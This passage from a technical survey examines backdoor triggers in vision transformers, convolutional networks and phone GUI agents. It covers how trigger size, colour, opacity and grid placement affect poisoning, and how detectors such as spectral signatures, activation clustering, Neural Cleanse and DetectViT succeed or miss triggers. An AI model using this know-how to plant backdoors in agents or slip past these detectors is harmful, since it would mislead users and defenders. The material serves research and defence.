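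Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, that the model could use for storage. The long patch tokens disappeared, and methods that locate objects from the model's features worked much better. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that registers move the excess attention to dedicated tokens but don't eliminate it.

Registers don't stop background patches from representing the whole image either. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) looked for the patch whose output vector was most similar to the summary token. This patch fell on the labelled object in 42.7% of images in a standard vision transformer and 41.5% in one with registers. They argue that training with one label per image encourages the model to spread information about the object into the more numerous background tokens.

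### Attention sinks in vision-language models

Language models, too, often give a large share of attention to a few tokens with little meaning, such as the marker at the start of the text. These tokens are called attention sinks. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that some image tokens also act as sinks in vision-language models. They appear at the same positions whatever word the model is processing, and most show irrelevant background. Removing them did little harm to the answers, and moving the attention they received to the rest of the image improved performance on a range of tasks.

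A sink leaves less attention for everything else. The trigger with a lead of 5 among 1,024 tokens gets 13% of the attention, but if one of the other tokens becomes a sink with a lead of 8, the trigger's weight falls to 3.6%. It still gets 148 times as much as each ordinary token. If the sink's own value is close to zero, the layer's output becomes weaker but contains the trigger and the background in the same proportions as before. A sink can therefore hide a trigger on a heatmap without hiding it from the model.

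Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, ran the closest test of whether sinks make models miss small details. They studied ten models on V*, the set of large photographs with small target objects. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the target and received at least 100 times the average attention per image token. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an average of 3.9 sinks per photograph received 66% of the attention on the image.

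The sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the language model's own text sink. The researchers removed the component in that direction from the image tokens' keys and left the queries and values alone. In the four models with strong sinks and full attention, most of the freed attention went to the text sink instead of the target object, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. When the researchers forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the target rose up to 2.6-fold, but accuracy still didn't improve.

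This is good evidence that sinks don't cause these models to miss small objects. It conflicts with Kang and colleagues' finding that redistributing attention helps, though the two studies tested different models and methods. The Gemma-4 models are an exception because most of their layers attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens. The question tokens therefore often can't attend to the text sink, and image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens contribute to the layers' output. None of these studies tested backdoor triggers, so a link between sinks and missed triggers remains speculative.

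Where the sinks originate matters for testing this. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that the language model gives more attention to encoder tokens with larger norms, which suggests that sinks can start in the encoder. The language model mattered more in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which use the same vision encoder with different language models. Sinks received 2% of the attention on the image in the first and 24% in the second.

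### What an attention map can prove

An attention map shows weights, but a token's effect also depends on its value vector. A token with 60% of the attention and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the output, while a token with 5% of the attention and a value vector of length 10 adds one of length 0.5. A background patch can therefore get more attention than a small trigger but have less effect on the model's answer.

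Zhang and colleagues found that the most-attended image token in Qwen3-VL-8B never lay on the target object. After they removed the sinks, it lay on the object in 47% of photographs, yet the model's answers matched the original ones 99% of the time. Someone who relied on the original attention map would have concluded that the model had missed objects it could identify.

Attending to the right region doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In the cropping study *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, models attended to the region containing the answer even when they answered wrongly.

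The choice of layer can also change the conclusion. By the last layer, other tokens may already hold the trigger's information, so the model no longer needs to attend to the trigger. Someone who examined only RelationFormer's last layer would have found slightly less attention on the green square than in the clean model.

To show that attention matters, researchers need to intervene on the model, such as by replacing the scene vector or switching off particular heads. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) removed heads from text models if their attention had shifted to the trigger word, then measured how far accuracy on triggered text recovered. To test the claim that attention fails in phone agents, researchers could record attention on the icon after plain poisoning and after the full method, then artificially raise that attention in the plainly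 poisoned agent. If the agent still chose the wrong action, lack of attention would not be the main problem.

Heatmaps of convolutional networks, such as those in Abad and colleagues' study of triggers, mean something different from attention maps, because standard convolutional networks have no attention weights. Researchers commonly compute these heatmaps from gradients, which show how strongly the score for a class would respond to small changes in the features at each position. The heatmaps are also coarse. A typical network ends with a 7 by 7 grid for a 224-pixel image, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and a 16 by 16 trigger would fill at most a quarter of one.

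Shi and colleagues avoided this mismatch by applying their similarity measure to both kinds of network. The best-matching position fell on the object in 68.4% of images for a convolutional ResNet, compared with 42.7% for the vision transformer. But similarity doesn't show which patches a model uses, either. When they masked the highest-scoring patches in the vision transformer's input, accuracy held up even with 70% of the image gone, whereas masking the lowest-scoring patches made accuracy drop sharply.

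## How size, contrast and placement change what is learned

A trigger's size, contrast and position affect whether a model learns the backdoor during training and, afterwards, whether a particular copy of the trigger activates it. For example, an attack can fail because an icon was too small to learn, or because another phone displays a learned icon smaller than it appeared in the training screenshots. The dispute over small triggers is mainly about learning, but many experiments measure the effect of changing a trigger that the model has already learned.

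### Squares of three sizes

The largest controlled comparison comes from Abad and colleagues, who trained more than 10,000 backdoored models. They used four convolutional networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet). The trigger was a black, white or green square, placed in the middle of the image or in one of the four corners. Its sides were 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's, so it covered 0.16%, 0.36% or 0.64% of the area. They poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training images.

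The success rate in this study apparently counts every test image that the model assigns to the target class, including images that belong in that class. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes, so a network that ignored the trigger would still score about 10%.

Small increases in trigger size sometimes raised the attack success rate sharply. With a black square in the bottom-right corner of CIFAR-10 images and a poisoning rate of 1%, ResNet-152's rate rose from 40% to more than 90% when the square's side grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width, which makes its area only 1.8 times as large. On MNIST, AlexNet's rate stayed at about 10% with white squares of 4% and 6%, so it had probably learned nothing about them, but it reached as much as 80% with a square of 8%.

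Abad and colleagues concluded that trigger size matters more than the poisoning rate. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the square's area and the number of poisoned images both vary by a factor of four. In some settings, the poisoning rate made a large difference with the 4% square and almost none with the 8% square. Phone agents also needed more examples to learn small icons. When Luo and colleagues increased the number of poisoned screenshots per icon from 1,000 to 2,000, their full method's success rate rose sharply to over 91%, and it passed 95% at 5,000.

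The training method may partly explain why the 4% and 6% squares failed so often. Abad and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features. A network trained this way can develop few new features for the square, so it mostly has to use existing ones. AlexNet barely learned the backdoor this way, so they retrained its last three layers. They concluded that backdoors are easier to learn when more of the network can change.

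A large area doesn't guarantee success either. The study also tested SSBA and WaNet, whose faint changes cover the whole image. At a poisoning rate of 2%, SSBA's best success rate was 90% and WaNet's was 59%, compared with 99% for the square. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%.

Heatmaps show how networks respond to a square once they have learned it. Abad and colleagues computed them for CIFAR-10 images with a black 8% square in the top-left corner. In clean networks, adding the square hardly changed the heatmap. In GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG with backdoors, the highlighted region moved towards the square, most clearly in ResNet and VGG. AlexNet, which had learned the backdoor poorly, highlighted the whole image. The researchers chose a setting where the attack worked, so the heatmaps can't explain why smaller squares failed.

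### Colour and position in the same experiments

White squares in the corners of MNIST images worked as triggers, but black ones had little success because those corners are already black. On CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, GoogLeNet went from 10% success with a black 4% square to almost 90% with a white one. Those two squares were in different corners, but the researchers report the same advantage for white when both were at the top right.

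The results for green are more surprising because the shade, with colour values of 102, 179 and 92, was less extreme than black or white. In the middle of CIFAR-10 images, squares smaller than 8% worked only if they were green, except in AlexNet. Green squares also worked best on TinyImageNet. Photographs vary a lot in brightness, and a black or white square changes the image much as an ordinary shadow or highlight does. Wang and colleagues' statistical analysis predicts that a trigger works better in a direction where clean images vary less, and a flat green square may change the image in such a direction. This explanation is tentative because only one shade of green was tested.

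Position had opposite effects in different datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small squares worked less well in the middle than in the corners, and an 8% square worked about equally well anywhere. On TinyImageNet, all the networks learned squares in the middle but mostly failed to learn those in the corners, where the success rate was usually near zero and never exceeded 40%.

Abad and colleagues suggest this is because objects are centred in MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not in TinyImageNet. Centring could explain why a central square, which overlaps the digit or object, is harder to learn in the first two datasets. But it doesn't explain why corner squares fail in TinyImageNet, since scattered objects should make all positions more alike. The datasets also differ in image size and number of classes, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of position.

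### Why small and faint triggers take longer to learn

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, measured how quickly a classifier takes up a backdoor as the poisoned examples gain influence. They trained classifiers with weights w to minimise

L(clean data, w) + β L(poisoned data, w) + λ Ω(w)

Here L is the loss, Ω is a regularisation term that penalises complexity, such as the squared length of w, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers raised β from 0, where the poisoned examples have no weight, to 1, where they have full weight. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images against β. If the curve falls steeply near β = 0, the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples have little weight.

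One study of simple two-class classifiers doubled the side of the trigger from 3 to 6 pixels on MNIST and from 8 to 16 on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it overlaid a pattern on the image and raised the pattern's maximum strength from 10 to 75. Larger and more visible triggers produced steeper curves, particularly under weak regularisation. Under strong regularisation, some classifiers remained accurate on clean images but failed to learn the backdoor, though this happened in fewer settings when the trigger was larger or more visible.

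A short calculation for a linear classifier shows why. A trigger t changes the classifier's score by w·t. To change the score by m, the weights need a length of at least m/‖t‖. If the trigger changes k pixel values by c each, then ‖t‖² = kc², and the penalty for learning it is at least

λm² / (kc²)

Doubling a square's side quadruples k and cuts this minimum to a quarter. Doubling the contrast has the same effect, while reducing the contrast to a tenth multiplies the minimum by 100. Strong regularisation can therefore prevent a model from learning a small or faint trigger, even though a linear readout could detect it perfectly. The study also found that the weight vectors of linear classifiers grew longer as they learned the backdoor, which is consistent with this.

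Deep networks had more capacity to learn the trigger. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two residual networks on all ten Imagenette classes. They labelled each triggered image as the next class in the list, so a network had to recognise both the trigger and the object. The table gives the share of triggered images to which the networks gave the intended wrong label.

| Network | Training passes | 5% poisoned | 15% poisoned |
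|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72.0% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.7% | 95.1% |

The larger network did better in every comparison, by 28 to 30 percentage points at the lower poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues also thought that networks with greater capacity were more vulnerable.

Both studies tested older model designs, and neither included a vision transformer. Cinà and colleagues also used patches much larger than icons. The smallest covered 1.1% of an MNIST image, about eight times an icon's share of a phone screen, and the largest covered a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image.

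### Size and intensity in GUI agents

Ye and colleagues tested noise patches on newer models in their experiments on GUI agents. The patches had sides of 5, 10, 20 and 50 pixels and noise intensities of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Larger patches worked better. Intensity made little difference when training updated the vision encoder, but it mattered more when training updated only the language model.

This fits the results from the older networks with mostly frozen layers. Training an encoder may strengthen its response to a faint pattern until later layers can use it easily. If the encoder is frozen, the language model can use only the response the encoder already produces, which is presumably weaker for fainter patterns. Low contrast is then mainly a problem for models whose early layers can't adapt to the trigger.

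Greatly enlarging the screenshots reduced success more than shrinking the patch did. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models scaling large screenshots back down.

Such scaling weakens noise especially, because neighbouring pixels are unrelated. Suppose a model shrinks a screenshot to a quarter of its width and height by averaging each 4 by 4 block. A 20-pixel patch of noise becomes 5 pixels wide, and averaging 16 independent values cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. A 5-pixel patch that had not been shrunk would be just as small but would have its full contrast. Shrinking the screenshot therefore weakens a noise trigger by reducing both its size and its contrast. A flat green square would lose area but keep its colour, apart from some blurring at its edges.

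### Training on one strength and testing on another

Most backdoor experiments use the same trigger in training and testing, so they can't separate learning a trigger from recognising a changed copy of it. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the training and test triggers separately in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*. They tested seven attacks with 13 kinds of trigger, mainly on a ResNet-18, and changed one measure of strength at a time, such as a patch's size or opacity. At an opacity of 1.0 the trigger replaces the pixels underneath, and at 0.1 it contributes a tenth of the resulting colour.

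Models trained on weak triggers usually also responded to stronger ones, but models trained on strong triggers often failed to respond to weak ones. Making the trigger moderately weaker than in training lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, however. In one example, a model was trained with a trigger at an opacity of 1.0, and the attack succeeded 99.65% of the time at that opacity and 91.62% of the time at 0.7.

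The arithmetic of blending suggests a reason. If an image pixel has the value x and the trigger pixel has the value q, blending at opacity α gives

(1 − α)x + αq = x + α(q − x)

A trigger blended into an image at opacity α changes the pixels in proportion to α. A vision transformer's patch embedding is linear, so the token at that stage also changes in proportion to α, and in the same direction at every opacity. Suppose the later layers compare the size of the token's change with a threshold. A model trained on triggers at full opacity could have a threshold at half the full-opacity change, so a trigger at 0.7 opacity would pass and one at 0.1 would not. A model trained on triggers at 0.1 opacity would have a threshold below a tenth of the full-opacity change, so every more opaque copy would also pass.

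A model trained only on faint triggers may never learn them. Using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues compared training at a single trigger opacity with training on a mixture of opacities 1.0 and 0.1, and recorded each model's success rate at the test opacity where it did worst. The best single-opacity model scored 10.61%, about chance for ten classes, while the model trained on the mixture scored 92.77%.

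If the single opacities included 0.1, the network must have failed to learn the trigger from faint examples alone, since otherwise it should have responded to stronger copies too. With the mixture, it may have learned the trigger from the clear examples first and then learned to respond to fainter copies. The mixture result shows that a ResNet-18 can detect the trigger at low opacity, so the failures with single opacities came from what the network learned and don't show that the faint trigger was lost among the image content.

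The result bears on the dispute about stability because a trigger can shift the internal vector in the same direction at every opacity and still fail when the shift is too small. A varying success rate alone therefore doesn't show that the direction is unstable. However, Lin and colleagues measured success rates, not internal vectors. After several nonlinear layers, a faint copy of the trigger might also shift the vector in a different direction. Comparing the shifts at each layer would show whether it does.

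The shift from blending also varies across images, because the factor q − x depends on the pixels under the trigger. A trigger's effect therefore varies partly with the background it covers, even at a fixed size, opacity and position.

### How a trigger falls on the patch grid

In a vision transformer, moving a trigger by a few pixels can change how many tokens it affects. Take a square with a side of s pixels, placed at random on a grid of patches that are P pixels wide. The square has s − 1 borders between neighbouring columns of pixels, and each border has a 1/P chance of coinciding with a patch edge. It therefore spans 1 + (s − 1)/P patches horizontally on average, and the same number vertically. The average number of patches it touches is

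(1 + (s − 1)/P)²

For patches of 16 pixels, this gives:

| Side of the square | Average patches touched | Chance of lying inside one patch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 1.4 | 66% |
| 8 pixels | 2.1 | 32% |
| 16 pixels | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| 32 pixels | 8.6 | 0% |

A 16-pixel square is the same size as one patch, but it lines up with the patch grid in only 1 of 256 positions. A square must be at least 31 pixels wide to be certain of covering a whole patch wherever it lands. A square that size covers 1.9% of a 224-pixel image.

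Placement affects how consistently individual tokens can represent a trigger. If an icon always appears in the same place, the model has to learn only one way of dividing it into patches. If it can appear anywhere, 16-pixel patches allow 256 alignments with the grid, and each puts different pixels into each token. The patch embedding turns these into different shifts in the token embeddings, which later layers must learn to treat as the same trigger. A flat square more than 31 pixels wide avoids much of the problem, because it always fills at least one token completely with its colour.

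Merging each 2 by 2 block of 16-pixel patches into one token reduces the average number of tokens a 16-pixel square touches from 3.75 to 2.2.

The grid doesn't prevent models from learning small triggers that move, as Ye and colleagues showed with a randomly placed noise patch. Luo and colleagues instead kept the notification in a fixed place to make training easier, so training didn't require the model to learn other alignments with the grid.

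### Moving a trigger across a face

The clearest study of the effect of moving a trigger after training is *Trembling triggers*, by Pasquini and Böhme (2020), on face recognition. They used an existing convolutional network that could identify 2,622 people and had a backdoor for a patterned square, whose designers had optimised its pattern for the network. Pasquini and Böhme changed only the trigger in the test images. With the original trigger, blended in at 70% strength, the attack succeeded on 89% of faces.

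Misplacing the square or covering part of it reduced success the most. Making it smaller reduced success much more than making it larger, which matches what Lin and colleagues later found for weak and strong triggers. Higher contrast or opacity increased success. Moving the square towards the centre of the image also increased success, but not in a second network, which estimated people's ages.

When the square was shifted slightly, success peaked at its original position and at multiples of 8 pixels from it. Pasquini and Böhme suggest that JPEG compression may be responsible, since it divides images into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. However, skipping the final compression step usually changed success by no more than one percentage point. The network's structure could also produce such peaks. A convolutional network that halves its resolution three times has an internal grid with a spacing of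 8 pixels, and a trigger that moves by a multiple of 8 pixels stays aligned with that grid.

The researchers also sorted the images by how far the square overlapped the face. The attack worked better when the two didn't touch, but at least part of this difference came from the faces themselves, because it was even larger when the researchers removed the square. Faces that the square didn't touch tended to be small, and the original network was already worse at recognising them. The poisoned network assigned most of its mistakes to the target person, with or without the trigger.

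The age network had the same problem more severely. Its attack success rate was below 85% with the original trigger and never fell below 40%, even with no trigger. Success rates for moved or shrunken triggers can be misleading unless researchers compare them with the rate on images without a trigger.

Pasquini and Böhme then printed the square, and eight volunteers held it next to their faces in front of a webcam. The printed square worked about as often as a digital one in the same positions, although the network was generally less confident. Lighting and camera noise apparently mattered less than position and size.

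### Phones with other resolutions

Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with notification icons. They used their full method to train an OdysseyAgent-App on screenshots of 1080 by 2400 pixels, then tested it on other screen sizes. In their main test, this agent averaged a 95.87% success rate.

| Test screen | Width divided by height | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1440 × 3120 | 0.46 | 93.73% |
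| 720 × 1280 | 0.56 | 89.40% |
| 1344 × 2992 | 0.45 | 87.27% |

The losses are small, but pixel count doesn't explain their order, since the screen with by far the fewest pixels came second. Distortion doesn't explain it either. If the agent squeezes every screenshot into the same square, the 1344 by 2992 screen should look most like the training screens, which share its width-to-height ratio of 0.45, yet it had the lowest rate. The notification may have differed in size relative to the screen or in position on the patch grid.

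These results show that a trained agent can still recognize icons it has learned well after moderate changes to them, but not whether plain poisoning would have taught it icons of those sizes. A direct test of placement would keep the screen size constant and move the notification a few pixels at a time.

### Noise patches compared with ordinary buttons

GUI agents often miss ordinary buttons, and it might seem that they would miss a small trigger at least as often. Ye and colleagues' results show otherwise. Their main test used ScreenSpot, a benchmark with more than 600 screenshots and 1,200 instructions. The fully poisoned models scored as follows without and with the patch:

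| Model | Found the described element, no trigger | Returned the patch's position |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71.6% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82.0% | 95.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 41.4% | 60.1% |

All four models located the patch more reliably than they did the ordinary elements. To find an ordinary element, a model has to follow the instruction and rule out similar elements, but it can find the patch without the instruction. An agent's errors on small buttons are therefore weak evidence that it would miss a small trigger.

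The two abilities still seem to be related. On both measures, all three Qwen models had their worst results on web pages, and LLaVA-NeXT had its best. Some property of the screenshots, such as resolution or layout, may affect how precisely a model can locate anything in them.

The high rates for noise may not hold for app icons, even larger ones, because an agent has to tell each icon from similar ones, as it does with buttons.

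### Which effects carry over between architectures

Larger triggers were easier to learn in linear classifiers, convolutional networks and vision-language models. The size required varies too much to give a general minimum. Squares covering 0.36% of the image often failed in the mostly frozen convolutional networks, while a noise patch that would cover about 0.015% of a phone screen usually succeeded in the Qwen models. Those experiments also differed in texture, the number of trainable layers and the required answer, so the gap can't be attributed to the newer architecture alone.

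The effect of contrast is less consistent because it depends on whether the early layers can adapt. The asymmetry between weak and strong triggers has broader support. Lin and colleagues report it for several convolutional networks and for vision transformers, and it also appeared for size in the face-recognition network. No one has tested it with icons in a phone agent.

The effect of trigger position differed in direction between datasets, even within the same four networks. In vision transformers, the patch grid is another source of variation. How well a model tolerates a shift in the trigger's position probably depends most on whether the trigger moved during training.

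## Whether a separable trigger is a detectable one

Researchers test whether a trigger is separable by fitting a probe to images already labelled as triggered or clean. A defender usually has no such labels and doesn't know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one. So a trigger that a probe can identify every time may still go unnoticed.

"Detectable" can also mean several things. A person might see the trigger in an image. Software might flag an image that contains it, either in the training data or while the model is in use. Or a defender might recognise a backdoored model without having any triggered images.

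Seeing a trigger, suspecting it, and detecting the backdoor in the model are separate tasks, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Anyone can see an app icon in a notification, but few people would suspect that it is a trigger. The slight warp that WaNet applies to an image is hard to see, but a scan of the model's weights can reveal the backdoor.

### Removing poisoned images from a training set

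In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry described an early method for finding poisoned training images. If an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of planes and labels them "bird", the images with that label form two groups: many real birds and a few planes. The defender trains a network on all the data and then takes these steps for each class:

1. Collect the internal vector of every image with that label, and subtract the class average.
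2. Find the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most.
3. Measure how far each vector extends along that direction, and square the result to get a score.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores.

The defender then retrains the network from scratch on the remaining images.

The method works because the poisoned images add variance to the class along one direction. Let ε be their share of the class and Δ the difference between the average poisoned vector and the average clean one. The poisoned group adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ. If this is large enough, the direction of greatest variation points roughly from one group to the other.

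Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the two groups, with less than a share ε of each on the wrong side of a cut-off, if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. With σ = 1, the averages must be 7.7 apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and 24.5 apart if 1% is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues made no attempt to find the smallest constant that would work. For a finite training set, their guarantee replaces the 6 with a 10.

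This test can miss a separable trigger. Suppose the averages for clean and poisoned images are 10 apart, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1 along the line between them. A probe trained on labelled examples would make almost no mistakes. But suppose the images also vary in lighting, with a variance of 9 in another direction. If 1% of the class is poisoned, the variance along the trigger's direction rises only from 1 to about 2, so the test scores images by their lighting and misses the trigger. If 10% is poisoned, that variance reaches about 10, which exceeds the variance from lighting, and the test finds the trigger.

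The poisoned share of a single class matters for detection, and it is often much larger than the overall poisoning rate. In a data set with ten equal classes, if an attacker relabels 1% of all images as one class, about 9% of that class is then poisoned.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, using a single pixel or a small X or L shape as the trigger. Their main results include eight attacks with 250 poisoned images each. The method removed every poisoned image in the four attacks with success rates above 97%. In the other four, as the success rate fell from 89.8% to 74.2%, the number of poisoned images it missed rose from 7 to 57. When the network learns a trigger poorly, the attack is weaker but the poisoned images are harder to find.

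The missed poisoned images had little effect once the networks were retrained without the removed images. Even the network with 57 poisoned images left in its training data assigned the target label to only 2.0% of triggered test images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

However, the method doesn't determine whether the data contain a backdoor. It always removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images from every class. If the assumed number is 250, it discards 3,750 of the CIFAR-10 training images, most of them harmless.

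### Splitting each class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also looked for two groups within each class. They reduced each vector from the network's last hidden layer to ten numbers, then clustered each class's vectors with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres, in this case two.

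When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned with a small pattern in the corner, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. On road signs with a picture of a sticky note as the trigger, the accuracy was 100%.

K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether the split means anything. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of deciding:

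- **Relative size.** Clean classes split into clusters of roughly similar size, at worst 70% and 30%. In poisoned classes, the smaller cluster was about as large as the poisoned share.
- **Silhouette score.** Poisoned classes scored 0.09 to 0.33 and clean ones 0.07 to 0.11, so the ranges overlap.
- **Retraining.** The defender trains a new model without one cluster and has it classify the images in that cluster. If they are poisoned, the new model mostly assigns them to their original class. This test separated all the poisoned clusters from the clean ones and was the one Chen and colleagues recommended.

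Silhouette scores can be misleading. For the class of warning signs, the score was 0.09 both with and without poisoned images, although k-means separated the poisoned images from the clean ones perfectly. Warning signs vary a lot, which probably lowers the score, just as varied screen content can in AgentRAE.

Clustering can also help a person see what is wrong. In the road-sign test, a mosaic of the suspicious "speed limit" images showed stop signs with sticky notes on them.

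Less noticeable triggers may be harder to cluster. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean vectors don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues did remove most images with single-pixel triggers, but they found that the two groups overlapped on simpler statistics, such as vector length. So whether a small trigger appears separable depends partly on the test.

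### Why a split in the last layer may not show the trigger itself

The separation appears only after the network has processed the images, and neither method worked well on the raw pixels. Clustering the raw pixels of the digits was only 58.6% accurate with 10% of each class poisoned, and Tran and colleagues couldn't detect their triggers in raw CIFAR-10 images even when the trigger was always in the same position.

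Training probably causes much of a trigger's separability. A network trained to label stop signs with a sticky note as "speed limit" must still label other stop signs correctly, so it strengthens whatever signal distinguishes the two, even if the trigger changes very few pixels.

The objects in the poisoned images also contribute to the separation. Poisoned images in the "speed limit" class still show stop signs, which the network has learned to distinguish from speed-limit signs. When Chen and colleagues plotted the vectors, the poisoned images lay close to clean images of their original class. A defender may therefore find the poisoned images because they show the wrong object, and the trigger may add little to the distance.

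A clear split between poisoned and clean images in the last layer is good evidence that the network has learned to treat them differently, but it doesn't show that the trigger stood out before training. Measuring the trigger's own effect requires comparing the same images with and without it, as in the calculation of the trigger direction.

### How a small trigger can help the defender

A defender who receives a finished model may have no poisoned images to cluster. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) proposed searching for the trigger instead. For each class, the defender looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to nearly every clean image. Most classes require a large change, but a class with a backdoor may need only a few altered pixels because the model already responds to the trigger.

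The search uses a mask with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pixel a new pattern replaces. The size of the change is the sum of the mask values. If the median size over all classes is M, the anomaly index of a class with size s is

|s − M| / (1.4826 × median of all |s − M|)

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class if its change is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2. In one backdoored road-sign model, the median was 64.5, the denominator was 13.2, and the smallest change was 16.1, equivalent to replacing about 16 whole pixels. The index for that change is 3.65.

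A smaller trigger is easier to find this way if it works on nearly every image. A faint pattern across the whole image may need a mask as large as those of the clean classes, so it might not stand out.

Luo and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse doesn't suit phone agents because they output open-ended sequences of actions, with no fixed list of classes to test. Typed text is open-ended, but the agents in their study choose from about ten types of action, so a defender could still search for a small change that makes the agent declare every task complete.

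The outlier rule is a more serious obstacle because it assumes that most classes are clean. In the study's larger test, nearly every type of action had its own trigger icon, and if all of them need only a small change, none stands out.

### Flagging images while the model is in use

DetectViT, which Huang and colleagues built on their attention measurements, checks each image as the model processes it. It uses those measurements in two tests, an agreement test for heads that converge and a spread test for heads that differ in how widely they attend. The defender runs a small set of presumably clean photographs through the model, 128 in the main experiments, and sets each test's threshold three standard deviations above the average score. DetectViT flags an image as triggered if its score exceeds the threshold on either test.

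| Attack | Trigger | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Flagged by agreement test alone | Flagged by spread test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | One local square | 100% | 1.58% | 100% | 80.35% |
| TrojViT | Several local squares | 90.8% | 5.94% | 90.4% | 44.2% |
| BadCLIP | One local square | 100% | 0.17% | 100% | 89.52% |
| BadVision | Faint pattern over the whole image | 96% | 3.00% | 0% | 96% |

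The last two columns give the share of triggered images that each test flagged by itself. The agreement test found nearly all the local triggers but none of the faint ones, which only the spread test detected.

Detection can depend on which part of the model a method examines. One competing method, which clusters the encoder's output vectors, detected only 5% of TrojViT's triggered images. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor being in the classification head, so the encoder's output contains little that the method can use.

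The false alarm rates matter a great deal when triggers are rare. In these tests, 5% of the images carried a trigger. If only one in 10,000 did, even BadCLIP's 0.17% rate would produce about 17 false alarms for each triggered image. The rate also depends on the photographs used to set the thresholds. For BadCLIP, it rose to 8.52% when the researchers used 128 pictures of food.

The results may not apply to app icons, which lack the optimised pixels of the three local triggers. DetectViT also needs a summary token, which some vision transformers don't have.

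### Scanning the weights

Karayalçin and colleagues tried to find backdoors in vision transformers from their weights alone. The classifier's final layer has one direction for each class, and an image's score for a class depends on how far the image's summary vector points in that direction. The researchers suspected that a backdoor creates a shortcut, in which early layers write information directly along the target class's direction.

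Their scan measures how closely the output weights of the early layers align with each class's direction, and gives each class a score based on alignments above a threshold. It then compares the two highest-scoring classes:

Z = (highest score − second-highest score) / spread of the other classes' scores

The spread is the standard deviation of all scores except the highest, with a minimum value to avoid division by zero. A Z above 3 suggests that the highest-scoring class is the target of a backdoor. The scan needs no images and takes about a minute per model.

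The scan found the backdoors of WaNet and BPP under many combinations of threshold and number of layers. SSBA was often a borderline case. The scan didn't work at all for patch triggers such as TrojanNN's.

The scan looks only at early layers, so this pattern fits the earlier finding that WaNet, SSBA and BPP reach the summary token sooner than patches do. A trigger that is hard to see in an image can leave more evidence in the early weights than a visible square does. The main tests used models known to have backdoors, so they don't show how often the scan would wrongly flag a clean model.

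### Looking for known triggers

A defender who knows some triggers in advance can train a detector to recognise them. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) does this with DBOM, a method that checks images before they are used for training. DBOM keeps CLIP's image and text encoders frozen and learns separate representations of triggers and objects. For example, it might label the trigger in an image "square patch" and the object "stop sign".

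The DBOM experiments used six known kinds of trigger, plus clean images, across the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and the 43 classes of a road-sign collection. The training data omitted some trigger-object combinations, such as a particular patch on yield signs. DBOM still named the trigger correctly in over 98% of test images. When 5% to 15% of the images were poisoned, it found 95.5% to 98.8% of the poisoned ones, and at least 98% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

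CLIP's encoder had no backdoor training, but its output still contained enough information to identify the triggers. This is evidence against the strongest version of the view that small triggers are drowned out. However, the photographs were originally low-resolution, so even a few altered pixels took up a larger share of the image than an icon does of a phone screen.

Stein and colleagues also gave their detector, DBOM, labelled examples of every trigger. It can recognise a familiar trigger on an unfamiliar object, but they acknowledge that finding entirely new triggers remains future work. Like a linear probe, DBOM shows that a trigger can be detected once someone knows what to look for.

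### What AgentRAE's defence tests measured

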